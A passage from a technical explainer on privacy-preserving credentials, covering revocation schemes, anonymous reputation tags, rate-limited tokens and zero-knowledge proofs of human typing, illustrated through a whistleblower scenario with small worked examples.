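The list also lets anyone count how many people leave Contoso each week. *CRSet* (Hoops, Gebele and Matthes, 2025) proposes a revocation method designed to protect the issuer's information as well as the holder's. *UPPR* (Rometsch, Lehwalder and colleagues, 2025) also hides the issuer's revocation pattern, and it lets holders stay offline. Each refresh of its revocation data costs the issuer $0.00002 to $0.00005 per credential, or $0.80 to $2 for Contoso's whole staff. However, Herbke and colleagues report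 that UPPR's public code produces the same token each time someone checks a credential within one refresh period, so those checks can be linked.

### Removing an entry from a membership list

Contoso could list the credentials that are still valid, and Alice could prove that hers is on the list, as holders do with World ID and zk-creds. *A Scalable, Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Identity and Verifiable Data Sharing Framework* (2025) describes how to revoke an entry when the list is a Merkle tree. The issuer deletes the entry, recalculates the root and publishes it in place of the old one. The journalist needs only the new root, which stays the same size however many people work at Contoso.

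The remaining employees have to update their hashes after each removal, because it changes some of those that connect their entries to the root. If Bob asked Contoso for just the hashes he needed, he would reveal that he was about to use his credential. He can avoid this by regularly downloading the whole list, which is about 1.3 megabytes at 32 bytes per entry.

### Putting the whole list into one number

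Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's dynamic accumulator lets members keep up with changes to the list without downloading it. The accumulator is a single number that represents everyone on the list, and the issuer can change it when somebody joins or leaves.

Contoso gives each employee a different prime number, x. It chooses a starting number g and a large number n, the product of two secret primes. It publishes A, which is g raised to the product of all the employees' numbers, modulo n. Each employee holds a number w, which is g raised to the product of everyone else's numbers, modulo n. Raising w to the power of x multiplies the exponent by the employee's own number, so w^x = A modulo n.

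For a small example, let n be 115 (5 × 23) and g be 2. Alice's number is 5, Bob's is 3 and their colleague Carol's is 7.

1. Contoso publishes A = 2^(5·3·7) = 2^105, which leaves 87 when divided by 115. Bob's w is 2^(5·7) = 2^35, which leaves 73. He can check that 73^3 also leaves 87.
2. Alice resigns, and Contoso removes her 5 from the exponent. The new A is 2^(3·7) = 2^21, which leaves 12.
3. Bob's w no longer works, because 73^3 still leaves 87. To update it, he finds two whole numbers a and b for which 3a + 5b = 1. The numbers 2 and −1 will do.
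4. His new w is A^a·w^b, or 12² ÷ 73. The square, 144, leaves 29. Dividing 29 by 73 gives 13, because 13·73 = 949, which also leaves 29.
5. Bob checks that 13^3 = 2,197 leaves 12, which matches the new A.

In step 2, Contoso can get from 87 to 12 without going through the whole staff list. It knows the two factors of 115, so it can work backwards from a number's fifth power to the number itself.

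Alice can't follow Bob's method, because she would need 5a + 5b = 1, and the left side is always a multiple of 5. She would instead have to find a number whose fifth power is the new A. Under the strong RSA assumption, this is infeasible for anyone who doesn't know the factors of n, provided n is of realistic size. A large quantum computer could find those factors.

To use his credential, Bob proves in zero knowledge that he knows a w and an x with w^x = A, and that x is the number in his signed credential. The journalist sees neither w nor x, and learns only that Bob is still on the list. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya note that revoking anonymous credentials had looked impossible, because a verifier who can tell valid holders from revoked ones seems to learn something about who they are.

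Bob needs to download only the changes since his last update. Everyone downloads the same file, so his request doesn't show which entry is his. After a two-week holiday, he has about 77 departures to process, and he can multiply their numbers together and handle them in one step. The journalist only has to fetch the current A. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya calculate that their method at most doubles the work of the credential system they add it to.

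### Designs from 2025 and 2026

In several newer designs, the holder proves that their credential is not on a list of revoked ones. In *Achieving Flexible and Secure Authentication with Strong Privacy in Decentralized Networks* (Xie, Song and Cai, 2025), each issuer sorts its list by the credentials' hashes. Suppose Contoso's list is 12, 30, 57 and Bob's hash is 41. He proves that 30 and 57 are neighbours on the list and that his hash lies between them, without revealing any of the three numbers. He can also hide his employer among about 1,000 others, which would suit a source who wants to reveal only that they work for some valve manufacturer.

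ShadowPath, by Herbke and colleagues, records revocations in a tree with 2^50 places, nearly all of them empty. Each credential has a hidden identifier that determines its place in the tree and a short fingerprint. When Alice leaves Contoso, the company revokes her credential by writing its fingerprint at that place. To show that Bob's credential has not been revoked, his phone downloads the revocations in bulk, rebuilds the tree and proves that his credential's place does not contain its fingerprint, without revealing the place. The recipient chooses which version of the tree the proof must use, so someone who has left can't choose one from before their credential was revoked.

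The team added this check to a modified copy of the EU's reference wallet, and a test verifier accepted all 60 presentations from an iPhone 13 Pro. They also compared a Merkle tree with 50 levels to a Verkle tree, which needs only five, but the Verkle proofs took 5.7 times as long on a desktop computer because each level is much harder to prove. The initial download for the Verkle version is just under 1 kilobyte per revocation, so Contoso's leavers would add about 2 megabytes a year to it.

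ShadowPath does not protect Alice if the recipient cooperates with Contoso. In the main design, each proof comes with a public code computed from the credential's hidden identifier, the recipient's challenge and a public random number. Contoso knows the identifiers because it signed them, so with a copy of Alice's proof it could compute the code for each employee until one matched. Herbke and colleagues exclude such collusion from their privacy claim. Even without collusion, their argument that two checks cannot be linked depends on an assumption about the hash function that they have not established.

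A private status check can't prevent tracking if the credential is linkable for other reasons. In one test, the status proofs were different each time, but the verifier still recognised the credential because the issuer's signed record stayed the same.

Pankova and Vakarjuk (2025), in *Credential Revocation Assisted by a Covertly Corrupted Server*, give the list to a single server that users have to trust only partly. Each credential contains random tokens, and the server distributes the tokens of revoked credentials. The server could hide a revocation from a newspaper, but Contoso and the newspaper could together prove that it had done so. Pankova and Vakarjuk assume this is enough to keep the server honest. PRETTINESS builds on their method.

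The server does not learn where people use their credentials unless a recipient helps it, but the recipient sees the same tokens and signature every time. The designers intend the system for occasions when people identify themselves, such as showing a driving licence, and it would not suit an anonymous source.

In *Do You Need a Receipt?* (Edalatnejad, Faust and colleagues, 2026), Alice's phone requests a certificate of her current status from several servers, which produce it together without learning whose record she asked for. Presumably this protection would fail if enough operators colluded, as with World's iris codes. Revocation takes effect in real time. If all 40,000 staff checked once a day, the 14.6 million queries a year would cost about $37 per server.

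| | Reported time | Other costs | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 0.7 seconds to prove, 2 milliseconds to check | 7.2 seconds for the issuer to revoke a credential, with 32,768 on the list | Issuers are honest |
| Herbke and colleagues | 2.3 seconds from request to decision | 94 MB initial download for 100,000 revocations (Verkle version) | The issuer publishes correct lists |
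| Vakarjuk and Pankova | 4.7 seconds to verify, excluding network delays | 32 MB download for 1 million revocations | The server won't cheat if others could prove it |
| Edalatnejad and colleagues | Under 1 second with over 1 billion credentials | $2.50 per server per million queries | Separate authorities run the servers |

These times come from different devices and cover different tasks, so they don't show which design is fastest. All four are quick enough for a journalist checking a letter.

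Methods that need a fresh proof from the holder's phone don't meet Buchner's requirement that checks work without the holder. Once Alice has left her job, she has little reason to help a networking site find out, but the site could remove her badge unless she renews the proof every month. In some other designs that Herbke and colleagues survey, the holder gives the site enough information to check the credential without further help for a chosen period, but this also lets the site recognise the credential each time during that period.

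### When an employer cancels a critic's credential

Contoso can misuse any of these methods. If it suspects that Alice wrote to the journalist, it can cancel her credential while she still works there. She can then no longer prove her employment to a second newspaper. Herbke and colleagues exclude unjustified revocation from their security claims.

Contoso could also use cancellations to identify an anonymous employee who posts every day on a message board that demands a fresh proof each time. If it has 40 suspects, it can cancel the credentials of 20. If the posts stop, the author is probably among those 20, and if they continue, the author is among the other 20. Halving the group each time would leave one suspect after at most six rounds. Staff would notice that their credentials had failed, but the company could blame a fault and issue new ones. The author could confuse the search by stopping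 for a few days at random. A board that checked employment only when people joined would prevent the search, but it would also let former staff keep posting.

A public count of revocations offers some protection against an employer that misuses them. Five or six people normally leave Contoso each day, so 300 revocations the day after a critical story would need explaining. Systems that hide how many credentials an issuer revokes and when would also hide this evidence.

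Contoso could also issue an irrevocable credential stating that Alice worked there on 1 March. The statement remains true whatever happens to her job, and for many stories it is nearly as useful as proof of current employment. But nobody could cancel the credential if someone stole it, and a company that wanted to silence its staff would not offer one.

### Proofs from before she left

Suppose Alice sends her letter in March and leaves in April. In June, her proof still passes a check against the March value of A but fails against the current one. The March value is the right one for checking the claim that an employee wrote the letter in March.

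However, Alice still has her old w, which works with the March value. She could write a new letter in June, make a proof from the old numbers and claim the letter dates from March. A journalist who sent her a fresh challenge in March knows when she replied, but other people need an independent timestamp, as with an old Crescent proof. *Practical Signing Right Revocation* notes that without timestamps, every signature made with a key becomes worthless once that key is compromised. A timestamp would also stop Contoso from discrediting a genuine letter by cancelling the writer's credential after publication.

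### Lost phones and stolen signing keys

A thief who can unlock Alice's phone can pose as a Contoso employee until somebody revokes her credential. She can report the loss to Contoso, but PRETTINESS also lets her revoke the credential herself. Each credential has two revocation tokens, one for the issuer and one for the holder, and Contoso does not learn that she has used hers. Her phone holds only part of her signing key, and a server holds the rest. Alice can tell the server to stop signing, and the server can detect when two copies of her phone's data are in use. Splitting the key also means she can make a proof only when the server is online.

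A thief who steals Contoso's signing key can make credentials for people who never worked there. A list of revoked credentials doesn't stop these forgeries, because Contoso can't list credentials it doesn't know exist. An accumulator can stop them, because the forged credentials' numbers are not part of A. But Camenisch and Lysyanskaya make the factors of n part of the organisation's secret key, and anyone who has the factors can compute a working w for any number. Contoso would be safer keeping the factors and the signing key on separate machines.

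After such a theft, Contoso has to replace its signing key and issue 40,000 new credentials, and earlier proofs without a timestamp become doubtful.

### Cutting off an abuser without a name

To revoke a credential in the usual way, Contoso has to know whose it is. If an anonymous employee sends threats to a newspaper, neither the newspaper nor Contoso knows whose credential was used. A service-specific pseudonym lets the newspaper block the sender, but other newspapers can't use it to recognise the same person.

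Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), an anonymous signature scheme in billions of computer chips, offers a way to withdraw a credential without tracking its holder. It revokes a signer by placing one of their signatures on a list (Jeudy and Sanders, 2025). Anyone who signs afterwards must prove that their key did not produce any of the listed signatures.

Suppose, using the numbers from the Schnorr example, that Bob, whose secret is 9, sends a threat. His signature includes a random number, 12, and the value of 12^9 modulo 23, which is 4. The newspaper adds 12 and 4 to the list as a pair. When Alice next signs a letter, she has to prove in zero knowledge that 12 raised to her own secret is not 4 modulo 23. Her secret is 7, and 12^7 modulo 23 is 16, so she can prove it. Bob can't prove the same about his secret, and nobody has learned his name. Each signer has to rule out every entry, so the work grows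 with the list.

Whoever controls the list can silence someone without knowing who they are. If Contoso controlled it, it could add the signature from Alice's letter and stop her from proving her employment again. Newspapers would therefore do better to keep the list themselves and agree on what counts as abuse. They may also want a milder penalty, such as a loss of reputation, for lesser offences.

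## Reputation tags: holding an anonymous sender to account

A system can give every sender a reputation that recipients can see and lower, instead of blocking abusive senders outright. Microsoft Research's *Rethinking trust in direct messages in the AI era*, a blog post from September 2023, proposed this for email, texts, social media messages and phone calls. Recipients learn how a sender has behaved towards other people without needing to know who the sender is.

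The post distinguishes reputed messages, which carry a tag showing the sender's reputation, from generic ones, which don't. A company might attach a tag to a billing query but not to an advertisement. In one example, someone claiming to be a distant relative texts a tag and then calls. The tag shows a medium reputation and the caller asks prying questions about the family, so the recipient hangs up and reports the call.

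### From an account to a lost reputation

*Sandi* (Durak, Laine and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a detailed design. Suppose Alice uses it to write to the journalist, and the reputation provider works in week-long periods.

1. Alice opens an account with the provider, which gives her a score.
2. Her phone makes a short-term signing key. It seals the matching public key and the journalist's address in two commitments and sends these to the provider, which can't see inside them.
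3. The provider encrypts her account number with a key that only it has. It then signs a tag containing the commitments, the encrypted number, the time and a rough version of her score, such as "high".
4. Alice signs her letter with the short-term key and sends it with the tag and the values that open the commitments.
5. The journalist's software checks the provider's signature, and checks that the tag matches the journalist's address and the key that signed the letter. It then displays "high".
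6. If the journalist finds the letter abusive, they send the tag to the provider, which decrypts the account number and adds one report to Alice's account. The provider accepts each tag only once.
7. The provider later uses that week's reports to update her score.

In the paper's example of a scoring rule, the provider tolerates a certain number of reports per period and deducts points for any beyond that. Suppose the maximum score is 10 and the provider deducts one point for each report after the third. Seven reports would lower Alice's score from 10 to 6. If each week with fewer than three reports restores half a point, she needs eight such weeks to return to 10.

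Recipients can't vote a sender's score up. If they could, senders would vote up their own scores unless recipients also had to identify themselves, as Durak, Laine and colleagues explained in a shorter 2023 paper, also called *Sandi*.

### What each party learns

The provider knows which account asked for a tag and when. Even after a report, it doesn't know who the message was for or what it said, though it may see the IP address of the person reporting. The journalist sees the rough score but can't tell from the tags whether messages from two email addresses came from the same person. The messaging service carries about 500 extra bytes per tag. It learns nothing new about an encrypted message, but if it can read the message, it can read the reputation too.

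Alice sees her score and the number of reports against her. The provider secretly leaves a random number of reports out of this count, so she can't work out whether the journalist reported her. To stop the provider from inventing reports, her phone adds a one-time token to each tag. The provider can get a usable token only from a recipient who reports her, and it has to show her the tokens to justify a lower score.

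The provider is the main danger to a whistleblower, because it can decrypt the account number in any tag it obtains. The design doesn't protect Alice if the journalist and the provider cooperate, and presumably a court could force them to. If each account belongs to a unique real-world identity, as Microsoft Research wanted, the account could lead to her name. A provider that accepted personhood credentials could register her under a pseudonym instead. Microsoft Research's recorded talk *zk-promises* (2025) presents another approach, adding reputation and blocking to anonymous credentials themselves.

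Durak and colleagues built a prototype and published its code. Issuing a tag takes the provider 158 microseconds, so a single processor thread could issue about 6,000 a second. They measured speed and proved several security properties, but did not test whether seeing a reputation helps people make better decisions. Their 2023 paper listed user studies of this question as future work.

### False reports and disagreements

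Contoso can't ruin Alice's score by sending in a thousand complaints, because it has none of her tags. If the journalist forwards her letter to Contoso for comment with the tag attached, Contoso can use that tag for one report. Several people she wrote to could also report her unfairly, and Durak and colleagues accept that the provider can't distinguish these reports from honest ones. The researchers advise senders to attach tags only when they expect the recipient to be fair.

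The missing reports also give Alice some protection. In each of the paper's two example settings, a sender can receive about 18 reports per period, on average, without losing points. But the same margin also protects someone who abuses a dozen people a week.

Recipients, not a moderator, decide what counts as abuse, and every report has the same weight, so a score partly measures how welcome the messages were. If a union organiser writes to 300 colleagues and 10% report the message, those 30 reports are about 12 more than the system typically ignores, so the organiser loses reputation. A fraudster who writes to 40 people and gets 10 reports probably loses none.

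Some fraud also goes unreported because the victims don't notice it in time. Tags expire so that nobody can save them up and report them all at once. If they expire after three weeks, a journalist who learns in the second month that a letter was false can no longer report it.

### New accounts and bought accounts

In Sandi, a new account starts with the maximum score, so a newcomer looks the same as somebody with a spotless ten-year record. This helps a first-time whistleblower, but it also lets a liar escape a bad score by opening a new account. Durak and colleagues leave this problem to whoever registers the accounts, and suggest identity checks, phone verification or some disadvantage for new accounts.

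The starting score also affects the market for accounts. An old account has no better reputation than a new one, so the only reason to buy an account is to get around the limit on accounts per person, as with a bought World ID. Starting newcomers on a low score would make throwaway accounts less useful, but it would also make old accounts worth more to buyers and make Alice's first letter look suspicious.

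Durak and colleagues prove that a sender can maximize their total gain over time while staying within the tolerated number of reports in every period except the last. In one case they work through, the sender's best plan is to save as much bad behaviour as possible for the final period. A hoaxer who needs to fool only one journalist once can treat the first period as the final one.

### Limiting how much each person can send

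A service can also limit the number of messages per credential without waiting for complaints. This requires a different code for each permitted message, whereas a service-specific pseudonym stays the same across messages. The sender's device calculates each code from the holder's secret, the service's name, the date and a counter that runs from 1 to the daily limit.

Suppose the limit is three, Alice's secret is 7, and the newspaper's name and today's date together hash to 3. The arithmetic is modulo 23, with exponents modulo 11, as in the Schnorr example.

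1. For her first letter, Alice adds the counter to her secret, giving 8. She finds the number that gives 1 when multiplied by 8, which is 7, because 56 leaves 1 when divided by 11. Her code is 3^7, or 2.
2. For her second letter, the sum is 9 and the matching number is 5. Her code is 3^5, or 13.
3. For her third letter, the sum is 10 and the matching number is also 10. Her code is 3^10, or 8.

Each time, she proves in zero knowledge that she used the secret in her credential and a counter from 1 to 3. For a fourth letter she would have to reuse a counter, which would repeat a code, so the newspaper would refuse the letter. Tomorrow's date gives a different hash and three new codes. With realistically large numbers, the newspaper can't tell that the codes 2, 13 and 8 belong to one person.

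With a limit of 20 messages per credential per day, sending a million messages in a day would take 50,000 credentials. At an invented black-market price of $10 each, those would cost $500,000, but the buyer could reuse them every day. Over 30 days, each credential would allow 600 messages at about 1.7 cents each, less than the 3 cents that each of Czybik and colleagues' tailored emails cost. The limit therefore works best if credentials are expensive or expire quickly.

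A separate limit for each service is also much weaker. A spammer who spreads the million messages evenly over 1,000 email providers needs only 50 credentials, because each one allows 20 messages at every provider. The providers could prevent this by leaving the service's name out of the calculation and sharing a list of used codes. The list wouldn't show which letters were Alice's, but whoever ran it would see when every message arrived.

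The codes differ, so a newspaper that relies on them alone can't recognise an abuser's next letter. For the same reason, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft standard that applies such limits to automated web clients, doesn't support blocklists.

### Privacy Pass and the search for a successor

Privacy Pass, an internet standard for anonymous tokens, is already widely used. An issuer signs tokens without seeing them, and a website accepts each one only once. The signing can use the small RSA key from the Crescent example, whose public numbers are 33 and 3. Alice's token is 4, and she picks a random number, 2. She sends the issuer 4·2^3 = 32. The issuer signs this by raising it to the power of its private number, 7, and dividing by 33, which again leaves 32. Alice divides by 2 and gets 16, the correct signature on 4. The issuer has never seen 4 or 16, so it can't recognise the token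 when she spends it.

An issuer can limit how many messages each person sends by giving them, say, 20 tokens a day. But Porcelli (2026) points out in *Clear Human Web* that the tokens Cloudflare and Apple use show only that somebody solved a puzzle or has a genuine device. Porcelli proposes an issuer that checks a person's EU identity wallet and then hands out a fixed number of tokens. The limit would work only once wallets stopped people from registering with the issuer under several pseudonyms.

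The issuer also has to sign every one-time token. Yun (2026), in *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, describes ARC, a draft standard in which one credential yields a fixed number of tokens for each site and purpose. ARC calculates its codes the same way as Alice's 2, 13 and 8. Only the organisation that issued a credential can check its tokens, so the newspaper would have to issue Alice's credential itself, perhaps after she had proved her employment.

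The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the standard, has abandoned ARC. *Late binding with PQ privacy* (Patton, 2026) explains how a quantum computer could link ARC's tokens. In the small example, an attacker who sees the codes 2 and 13 works out that 3 must be raised to the powers 7 and 5 to produce them. Reversing Alice's first steps then gives the sums 8 and 9. With realistic numbers, two sums that close together almost certainly come from the same secret. Somebody who kept the newspaper's records until such a computer existed could therefore group Alice's letters. Ordinary Privacy Pass tokens don't have this weakness, although a quantum computer could forge them.

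The working group stopped work on 22 July 2026 because it could not find an attractive version that avoided the problem, according to the draft's history under Hernandez, Yun and Wood. One alternative is Anonymous Credit Tokens, a draft by Schlesinger and Meunier of Google and Cloudflare. Each credential starts with a number of credits, which the holder spends. Patton considers the draft's current form safe from quantum linking.

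Checking a zero-knowledge proof for every message also takes computing power, which an attacker can exhaust by flooding the server with requests. *STAR* (Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2026) moves the check into a protected area of the server's processor that the server's owner can't read. The prototype handles about 13,900 requests per second per processor core. The system relies on the hardware to protect users' secrets, and on registration checks to stop one person from opening several accounts.

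### One careful impostor and a million emails

The food delivery hoaxer had to convince one journalist, while a bulk mailer needs only a small fraction of a million recipients to respond, so a defence that works well against one can do almost nothing against the other.

| | One careful impostor | A million emails in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation tag | A new account has the top score, and a single report doesn't lower it | Reports lower the score, but only weeks later |
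| Limit of 20 messages a day | The impostor needs only one | The sender needs 50,000 credentials if all services share the limit |
| Proof of employment | Stops an outsider with no company account, but not a dishonest employee | Stops the same outsider, but one employee can make a million proofs |

Sandi lowers a bulk mailer's score slowly because it counts a week's reports only after recipients can no longer report that week's tags. If tags expire after three weeks, the first week's reports lower the score at the end of the fourth week. Until then, every message shows the original reputation. The provider sees each request for a tag, so it could prevent most of the damage by limiting how many it issues to each account.

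Proofs of employment also need a limit on use. Crescent takes 28.5 milliseconds per presentation, so one employee with a valid token could make a million unlinkable proofs in about eight hours. A newspaper could restrict each Contoso employee to 20 letters a day by requiring a message code along with the proof. This limit would not stop the false Daniel Reed, who could also send 20 letters a day and might need only one.

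## Proof of human typing: showing that a person wrote the text

Alice can attach a valid proof of employment to a letter that a chatbot wrote. She can also give an AI agent access to her credential and let it write and send the letter for her.

Real people with real accounts already submit machine-written text. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* covers three studies with 928 paid participants on the survey site Prolific, run between May and July 2025. The researchers recorded keystrokes and compared them with the submitted answers. About 9% of participants submitted text that they had apparently not typed, despite measures to discourage this. The true share may be higher, because checking for pasted text and missing keystrokes would not catch someone who retyped a chatbot's answer.

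### Why the finished text doesn't settle it

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 642 abstracts of academic papers. Neither detector flagged any of the originals from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots were common. The team then asked a language model to improve the prose of each abstract, as an honest author might. Pangram flagged 64–80% of the polished versions, depending on the period, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. When the team ran the machine-written versions through a "humanizer", software that rewrites text to evade detection, the detectors caught at most 4% of them. An honest writer who polishes a paragraph with AI is therefore more likely to be flagged than a cheat who uses a humanizer.

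*Attacking Only Half the Data (2026)* reports tests of nine detectors on human text with small alterations. Adding invisible characters made detectors flag up to 98% of human documents as AI-written, and they wrongly flagged short texts, such as Alice's letter, most often. In *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025) asked 44 students, researchers and academics to pick out AI-assisted answers themselves, and the participants did about as well as chance.

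### Recording how somebody writes

Another approach is to look at how the text was typed. People who compose as they type tend to pause, go back and delete, and they slow down at complicated passages. People who copy a text type more evenly. In *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, Condrey (2026) puts the correlation between complexity and typing delay at 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying.

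Alice has good reasons to keep such a recording private. Typing rhythm can identify a person, and researchers have linked it to emotional states and early Parkinson's disease. Contoso could compare the recording with her typing at work if it obtained a copy.

David Condrey, of the company Writerslogic, proposed a zero-knowledge version in March 2026. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* describes a system called ZK-PoP, which would work like this for Alice:

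1. A program on her computer records her keystrokes, pauses and edits, and makes a checkpoint every 30 seconds.
2. It summarises each checkpoint in 12 numbers. One measures how irregular the gaps between keystrokes are, and another how much she slows down at complicated passages.
3. Meanwhile, it computes a long chain of hashes, each from the one before. Extra processors can't speed this up, so a finished chain is evidence that time has passed.
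4. It hashes the previous checkpoint together with her latest edits and a commitment to the 12 numbers, which ties the checkpoints to one developing text.
5. It makes a zero-knowledge proof for each checkpoint.

The proof shows that sampled links in the chain are correct and that each of the 12 numbers is within three standard deviations of the population average. It also shows that the checkpoints are in order and at least 25 seconds apart, and that their hashes are consistent with each other. The journalist learns whether each checkpoint passes and how long Alice claims to have spent, but does not see her drafts or typing.

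The program can prove the order of its checkpoints without revealing their times. Suppose it makes two checkpoints, at times 2 and 5, and commits to those times using the random numbers 4 and 6. Modulo 23, the first commitment is 2^2·3^4 = 2 and the second is 2^5·3^6 = 6. Dividing the second by the first gives 3, which equals 2^3·3^2, a commitment to the gap of 3 between the two times. The program then proves that this hidden gap is long enough, much as Crescent proves that a token hasn't expired.

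In Condrey's measurements, generating the proofs for an hour of writing took 23.4 seconds on an Apple M3 computer and about 70 seconds on an older laptop. Each checkpoint's proof is 256 bytes and takes 8.2 milliseconds to check, so an hour's writing produces about 30 kilobytes of proofs that take about a second to check.

### What the journalist has to trust

Condrey assumes that the writer may be lying and may control the whole computer, including its clock and keyboard input. The journalist therefore doesn't have to trust Alice's computer. But the proof shows only that somebody has numbers that fit the rules. Software can also produce such numbers, so the proof can't show that the keystrokes came from a keyboard.

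The hash chain is meant to make forgery slow. The proof samples two links per checkpoint, so a forger who skips the work for a tenth of the links has an 81% chance (0.9²) of passing one checkpoint, but only about a 1.5% chance of passing 20 in a row. However, a patient forger can do all the work by leaving the computer running for an hour.

It is also unclear whether the proof checks the links at all. The chain uses the hash function SHA-256. By Condrey's count, one SHA-256 step needs about 25,000 constraints, but the whole check of sampled links uses only 12,847. The paper's formula also uses a different hash function, Poseidon, which would not reproduce a SHA-256 chain.

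Alice has to trust the program as well, because it sees everything she types. She would be unwise to run it on a laptop that Contoso manages. As with Crescent, anyone who kept the secret numbers from Groth16's one-time setup could forge proofs.

### Error rates from simulated forgers

In Condrey's main test, the system classified 96.8% of sessions correctly, or 94.2% after adding noise to protect the privacy of the people whose typing set the limits. The test used synthetic sessions, and its forger only picked random values within the limits. Condrey also simulated more capable forgers and calculated their chances of passing an hour-long session.

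| Simulated forger | System as built | With two extra checks |
|---|---|---|
| Picks random values within the limits | Under 1 in 1,000 | Under 10^-16 |
| Imitates human averages and rhythm | Under 1 in 10 | Under 10^-12 |
| Knows the rules or learns them by trial | Nearly certain | Under 10^-14 |

So the system as built fails against anyone who knows how it works. One proposed extra check examines the 12 numbers together, because each can be normal while the combination is not. The other examines how they change from one checkpoint to the next.

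The tiny figures in the last column come from multiplying the chances of passing each checkpoint. With the extra checks, a forger who knows the rules still passes about 67% of checkpoints, so the chance of passing the whole session is calculated as 0.67 raised to the 96th power. Condrey counts the hour's 120 checkpoints as 96 because neighbouring ones resemble each other. But this calculation treats the 96 as independent. If a program instead passed either all of a session's checkpoints or none, its chance of passing the session would be about two in three.

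The same multiplication gives honest writers a very low pass rate. By Condrey's figures, typing that matches human statistics passes the 12 range checks 96.8% of the time. If the results at each checkpoint were independent, an honest writer would pass all 120 only about 2% of the time. Real people type fairly consistently, so most would do far better and a few with unusual habits far worse. Forgers can be consistent too, so the multiplication may not hold for them either.

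Condrey acknowledges that the forgeries are simulated, and proposes a study of at least 200 writers followed by attacks from independent testers. Until somebody carries these out, the claim that the system resists forgery rests mostly on argument, unlike the proving times, which were measured.

### Retyping a chatbot's letter

Alice could read a chatbot's letter off her phone and type it into the recorder. The range checks probably wouldn't stop her, because Condrey based the timing limits on the typing of 168,000 volunteers who were also copying phrases.

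Condrey had already shown the weakness of timing checks in January 2026, in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*. In an existing collection of recordings, 34 people had retyped essays by a language model, and all 34 sessions passed a check designed to catch automated typing by measuring how much the gaps between keystrokes varied. On that measure, copying and composing were so similar that even an ideal rule for telling them apart would be wrong about 47% of the time. Condrey concluded that keystroke timing can confirm that a person was present, but not that the person was the author.

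The March paper therefore adds a test of revisions, since people who compose a text rework it more than people who copy one. Condrey reports that this test wrongly rejects 4.1% of genuine writers and accepts 6.3% of retypers, and attributes these rates to ScholaWrite, described as a collection of writing by 143 students. But Le, Wang and colleagues (2025), who made the collection, describe 10 graduate students working on five papers in *ScholaWrite*, and mention no copying task. The source of the retyping figures is unclear, so they are weak evidence. Part of the test is also outside the zero-knowledge proof, so Alice would have to reveal some statistics about her edits.

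Mehta and colleagues provide better evidence, though for their own detectors and not for ZK-PoP. They used the same 34 people's recordings but looked at many more features, including backspaces and spelling mistakes. They report F1 scores, which drop with both missed copies and false accusations. The best of their three detectors scored about 91% on retyped text. For 90 other people who paraphrased a chatbot's answer as they typed, the three scored 76–87%. When detectors were trained on some collections and tested on others, scores ranged from 54% to 88%. Calling every text copied would score 67% if half of them were, so some of these detectors were useless on unfamiliar data.

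An honest writer can also look like a copier. *Detecting Academic Misconduct Using Learning Analytics* describes an experiment in which 62 students composed a text, copied someone else's and retyped their own. The analysis separated composing from both kinds of copying, so retyping one's own draft looked similar to copying a stranger's. A whistleblower who drafts her letter on paper before typing it could therefore fail a typing check.

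### Software that types like a person

Imitating human typing takes little skill. The Chrome Web Store lists 5,000 users for *SynthTyper*, an extension that types text into Google Docs the way a person would. In Condrey's January tests, simulated forgeries got past five timing-based classifiers at least 99.8% of the time.

Mehta and colleagues also tested their three detectors on forged keystrokes, which fooled two of them more than 93% of the time. After the team retrained those two on examples of the forgeries, they caught all of them. The team warns that this is little evidence of how well they would catch forgeries made by other methods, so a detector would need retraining whenever forgers changed methods.

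Condrey argues that a device feeding false keystrokes into ZK-PoP would struggle, because it would have to keep pace with the hash chain and slow down at the right passages. The paper doesn't report a test with such a device.

### Dictation, disability and help from AI

A person who dictates a letter produces few keystrokes or none. Davalos and Zhang (2026) note in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* that dictated text and drafts imported from another program both look like pasted text in a typing record. ZK-PoP has no separate route for dictation, and Condrey expects institutions that require a typing proof to treat a missing proof as a failure.

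Condrey recognises that older people, people with motor or visual impairments and people who write in other scripts may fall outside the normal range. Widening the limits from three standard deviations to four would admit more of them, but lowers accuracy in the simulations from 94.2% to 91.5%. Separate limits for each group are another option, but the proof would then reveal the writer's group and shrink the anonymity set. Condrey has not tested the system with any of these groups.

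Text written with some help from AI is even harder to classify. Davalos and Zhang analysed 1,447 sessions in which writers could accept suggestions from GPT-3. They also simulated sessions in which a writer pasted in nearly all the text and then edited it lightly. Their classifier caught almost all the simulated pasting and wrongly flagged only one real session, but it often confused writers who took many suggestions with writers who took few or none. About 93% of the characters the model contributed stayed in the final texts. A writer can therefore take much of a letter from a model, a phrase at a time, without leaving a suspicious record. Condrey concedes that ZK-PoP doesn't reliably catch people who mix their own writing with pasted passages either.

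### Joining the typing proof to Alice's job

ZK-PoP is supposed to show that a person composed the text, without showing who. Condrey leaves identity to a separate signature, and Alice's proof of employment can serve that purpose.

1. Alice spends 20 minutes typing her letter, which produces 40 checkpoints and about 10 kilobytes of proofs. The last checkpoint commits to the finished text.
2. She makes a Crescent proof that she has a Contoso token and ties it to the letter as before, but adds the typing proofs to the hashed challenge.
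3. The journalist checks both proofs and confirms that they refer to the same letter. If Alice corrects a comma after the last checkpoint, they no longer match.

If everything works as intended, the journalist learns that somebody composed the letter at a keyboard and that somebody with a Contoso token endorsed it, but these may be different people. Bob could have typed the letter and passed it to Alice, or an outsider could have typed it and paid her to sign it.

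The program could have Alice's phone sign every checkpoint as she types. The signatures would show that her phone took part throughout, but not that she was the one typing. Comparing the typing with an earlier sample of hers would be stronger evidence, but somebody would have to keep that sample, which could identify her. Even proof that Alice typed every word herself would not show that the allegation about the valves is true.

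### Composing a text and vouching for it

The journalist might do better to ask only whether a Contoso employee takes responsibility for the letter, which is what people normally understand a signature to mean. A manager who signs a letter that an assistant drafted is responsible for what it says, and few recipients would feel deceived if they learned who typed it.

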